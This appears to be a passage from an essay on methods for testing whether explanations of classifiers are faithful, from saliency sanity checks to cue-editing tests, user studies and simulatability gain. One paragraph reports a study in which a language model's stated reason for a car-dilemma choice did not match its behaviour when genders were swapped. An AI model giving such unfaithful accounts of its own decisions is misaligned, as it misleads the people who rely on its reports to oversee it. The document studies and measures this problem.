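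Researchers can also design a method to do well on these scores. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network to produce heat-maps with the highest possible insertion score. A high insertion score is weak evidence that these heat-maps are accurate, because the network was trained to achieve it. They also ran other tests, including one that randomises the classifier's weights.

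### Randomising the weights

A heat-map that depends on what a classifier has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. They also compared the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels, which memorised over 95% of its training examples but did no better than chance on new ones.

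Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation is a variant of gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a classifier.

Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several groups of layers had random weights, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched those in the original map. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have concluded that they explained the same network.

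Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A program that shuffled a heat-map's pixels in a way that depended on the weights would pass, although its maps would be useless. Failing isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the pictures. A method may fail on pictures of one object on a blank background because there is little else to highlight. When the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

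The weight test requires access to the weights. A researcher with only the outputs can instead compare explanations of two classifiers trained on different data. This comparison also works for class-level explanations and could show whether a word such as "water" comes from the classifier or from the image generator.

### Predicting labels from a class-level explanation

A class-level explanation should predict what the classifier does with new inputs. To test this, researchers can turn the explanation into a rule, apply it to inputs that weren't used to produce the explanation, and count how often the rule matches the classifier's label. Hase and Bansal had people make the predictions, but a fixed rule keeps out what people already know about the class. For example, someone who reads that the classifier responds to water may still predict "waterbird" for a duck on a lawn because they know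 that ducks are waterbirds.

Suppose the new inputs are 100 photographs with the same mix as the toy class, plus 100 photographs of short-billed birds on land, which the classifier labels "landbird". Suppose also that 85 of the 90 photographs with water are mostly blue, and none of the others are.

| Rule for "waterbird" | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Has water or a long bill | 100% |
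| Has water | 95% |
| Is mostly blue | 92.5% |
| Has a long bill | 65% |
| Has feathers | 50% |

The landbirds show that "has feathers" is a poor explanation. But "mostly blue" does almost as well as "has water", even though the toy classifier ignores colour. Šekrst and Geld describe the same problem with labels for a network's internal features. A label can predict well because it names something correlated with the real cause, and then fail when the data change.

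### Changing the cue in many inputs

To separate water from blueness, researchers have to change one without the other. They can remove the cue from a random sample of the class, add it to inputs outside the class, and record the average change in score and how many labels change. The average change in score estimates what *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* calls the causal concept effect.

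| Change to 100 photographs | Labels changed by water | Labels changed by the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the cue from waterbirds | 70 | 10 |
| Adding the cue to short-billed birds on land | 100 | 100 |

Adding either cue changes every landbird's label, so by this measure the two look equally important. But removing the water changes many more labels than removing the other cue. Removing one cue at a time still misses the 20 waterbirds that have both cues, because they keep their label when either one is removed. Removing both cues changes all 100 labels, so pairs of cues are worth testing as well as single ones.

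The edits need a control, such as replacing one lake with another. If that lowers the score as much as removing the lake does, the editing caused the drop, rather than the absence of water.

### Searching for exceptions

Researchers can also look for inputs that contradict the explanation. To test "the classifier responds to water", they could collect photographs without water and inspect those with the highest "waterbird" scores. In the toy class, these are the long-billed birds on land, which reveal the second cue. They should also inspect photographs that contain water but score low.

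A single exception refutes the claim that the classifier always needs water, but not the claim that it usually does. To test the weaker claim, researchers need a random sample to estimate how common exceptions are. If 100 randomly chosen members of the class include no exceptions, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the class are exceptions. A targeted search finds rare cases faster but can't measure their frequency. If the collection has no images of long-billed birds on land, researchers have to edit or generate some.

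### DEXTER's cue test

Carnemolla and colleagues used a version of the adding test to check DEXTER's written reports for invented cues. For each of 30 ImageNet classes, a language model extracted up to five visual phrases from the report. Stable Diffusion then generated 100 pictures from the prompt "a picture of a [class]" and 100 from the same prompt with the phrases added. The researchers counted how many pictures in each set the classifier assigned to the class.

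The average rose from 64.7 to 81.1, an increase of 16.3 with a 95% confidence interval of 7.4 to 25.2. The count rose for 20 classes, fell for three and stayed the same for seven, which were already at 100 and could not improve. The largest fall was for "rifle", from 85 to 68, after the test added people in dark clothing, jackets and sunglasses. Class names with report phrases added also scored higher than the texts from DEXTER's own search, which averaged 75, so the search had not found the highest-scoring description of every class.

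Carnemolla and colleagues describe this as testing the single most salient cue, but many prompts added several phrases at once. The prompt for "balance beam" added five, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Other phrases partly repeat the class name, such as "women wearing miniskirts" for "miniskirt". The phrase "ice hockey gameplay", added for "puck", may simply have helped the generator draw the right object. Adding equally long phrases from another class's report would have been a good control.

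If the count is still higher with such a control, it shows that adding the cue to these pictures makes the classifier more likely to choose the class. It doesn't show that the cue explains the classifier's typical predictions. For example, the count for "snorkel" rose from 41 to 94 when the prompt added "young individuals and sharks". Even if the sharks caused the increase, few real snorkelling photographs contain sharks, so the classifier must usually recognise the class by something else. Similarly, adding a long bill in the toy example changes every landbird's label, but the labels of only 10 of the 100 waterbirds depend on it. To measure how much the classifier usually relies on the cue, the researchers would have to remove it from ordinary photographs that the classifier assigns to the class.

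### Known answers

If researchers control what is in the pictures, they can measure which features a classifier uses and then mark people's answers right or wrong. For *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. The position of the legs defined the animal. In the training pictures, colour and block shape were also associated with the class, but background and posture were not.

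To check what the classifier had learned, they changed one attribute at a time and recorded how the classifier's score changed. The last column shows how much of the variation in the score change a straight-line fit explains.

| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
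| Bending (posture) | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

The researchers then recruited 240 people with academic degrees and split them into three groups of 80. One group saw 50 example pictures sorted into columns by the classifier's score. Another saw counterfactuals, rows in which a picture gradually changed from one animal to the other. The third saw concepts extracted automatically from the network and shown as highlighted regions. Everyone judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers, which left 192 participants.

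| Explanation | All attributes | Leg position | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Example pictures | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

People did much better with plain examples than with concepts, and counterfactuals were not significantly better than the examples overall. People who saw concepts did worse than guessing, and most of them wrongly thought that colour was irrelevant and background was relevant. A highlighted region can't show whether the animal's colour or its shape mattered, because both occupy the same pixels.

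Counterfactuals helped people notice the colour bias, but the background also changed slightly along each row, and 12 people took this as evidence that the background was relevant. A preference study would probably not have detected this mistake.

Which answers count as correct still depends on how the researchers define relevance. Bending the animal flipped nearly as many predictions as changing the shape of its blocks, but the researchers counted shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant because only shape pushed the score in a consistent direction. A participant who took "relevant" to mean "can change the label" could reasonably have disagreed.

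Researchers can also test explanations of single inputs on tasks where they know which parts of the input should matter. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) generated sequences of ten drum hits and trained a network to count the kicks with 97% accuracy. A good explanation should highlight the moments when a kick sounds. SHAP was the worst of the methods they compared by this standard, but the best on a deletion-type score. The kick locations are only a proxy for what the network uses, since it may need just the start of each kick. But the ranking of methods stayed the same when the researchers progressively cut off the end of each kick.

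### What faithfulness requires

Two tests can disagree because one is badly designed, or because they measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the second is common. They sort eight criteria for single-input explanations into three groups:

- Correspondence: the attributions should predict how much the score changes.
- Dependence: changing the highlighted features should change the score.
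- Retained support: the highlighted features alone should keep the score high, or changing the others should leave it alone.

They describe every criterion by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable result for each, and how to combine the results. In their view, an explanation doesn't settle these choices, since a heat-map doesn't indicate whether the highlighted features are sufficient for the classifier's output or whether the output depends on them. Researchers therefore have to choose a criterion that fits how people will use the explanation.

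The toy photograph with water and a long bill shows how much the first choice can matter. Its Shapley values are 0.62 for the water and 0.32 for the bill, and its single-removal effects are 0.39 and 0.09. A correspondence criterion called infidelity adds up the attributions of the removed parts and takes the squared difference from the actual drop in score:

| Parts removed | Error of the Shapley values | Error of the single-removal effects |
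|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.053 | 0 |
| Both together | 0 | 0.212 |

Either explanation is perfect if the researcher picks the matching comparison.

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for choosing the reasons in credit-denial notices. The procedure lists the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors each have a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the applicant's credit use wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

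Ranking factors by their individual effects isn't always better. For example, a penalty might apply when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would appear in the notice.

I find this a persuasive explanation of why tests disagree, but researchers could also use it as an excuse to choose the criterion their method meets.

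Committing to a criterion before computing scores would prevent that. The analysis covers only explanations of single inputs, but class-level explanations are just as open to interpretation. "The classifier responds to water" could mean that water is sufficient for the label, that most predictions depend on it, or that it raises the average score.

### Helping an observer predict nearby cases

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes a single test of faithfulness: whether reading an explanation makes it easier to predict the model's answers to similar inputs. If observers predict correctly with probability $A_0$ without the explanation and $A_1$ with it, the normalised gain is

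$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation produces. Going from 75% to 80% is a gain of 20%, and a negative gain means the explanation misled the observers.

One study tested 18 language models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had each model explain its answers. Five other language models, rather than people, then used the explanations to predict each model's answers on related inputs, which were real cases from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. The explanations improved these predictions for every model tested, with gains between 11% and 37%. The gain also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

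Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

A gain might come from any sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the substitutes achieved about nine tenths of the gain. The other models may have used similar criteria, in which case their explanations were partly accurate too. But most of the gain doesn't depend on a model's special knowledge of itself.

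In Shanklin and colleagues' terms, this proposal chooses to compare the original with real neighbouring cases, count correct predictions as favourable and average them. That suits someone who wants to predict what the model will do next, but the result also depends on the observers. An accurate explanation that they can't interpret scores nothing, while one that names a correlated feature can score highly. Language models and people may also differ in which explanations they can use.

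### Accuracy first, then clarity

A study that combines these tests with a preference study could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim each explanation makes, including its level and the inputs it covers. A class-level claim might be that removing water changes the label of most photographs that the classifier calls "waterbird".
2. Train some classifiers with a planted cue and some without it, and check by editing pictures that only the first group uses the cue. Discard methods that report the cue equally often for both.
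3. Test the remaining methods on the classifier of interest, using the tests for the right level:

| | Sample-level explanation | Class-level explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Altered copies of the photograph | A random sample of the predicted class, plus inputs outside it |
| Main test | Remove the highlighted part and, separately, random parts of the same size | Remove the cue throughout the class and add it to other inputs |
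| Prediction | The scores of new altered copies | The labels of new photographs |
| Exceptions | Combinations of removed parts | High scores without the cue and low scores with it |
| Control | A heat-map made without the classifier | The class name, or a descriptor from another classifier |

4. Set the pass marks before seeing any results, and repeat the removal tests with at least two kinds of replacement. If the controls pass as often as the real explanations, the tests are too easy.
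5. Report how often each method passes. If a method passes on 36 of 40 randomly chosen classes, its pass rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 96%.
6. Show people the explanations from the surviving methods, without naming the methods, and ask which is easiest to understand. Compare explanations only at the same level.
7. Ask a separate group to predict the classifier's output from each explanation, to check that people understand it as the researchers intended.

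Researchers should base the ranking in step 6 only on inputs or classes where every surviving method passed. Otherwise, a method that is usually accurate could win votes with a clear but false explanation. The cases where every method passed may be the easier ones, so researchers should report the pass rates from step 5 beside the ranking. A method that people find slightly less clear may still be the better choice for an auditor if it passes on many more classes with spurious cues.
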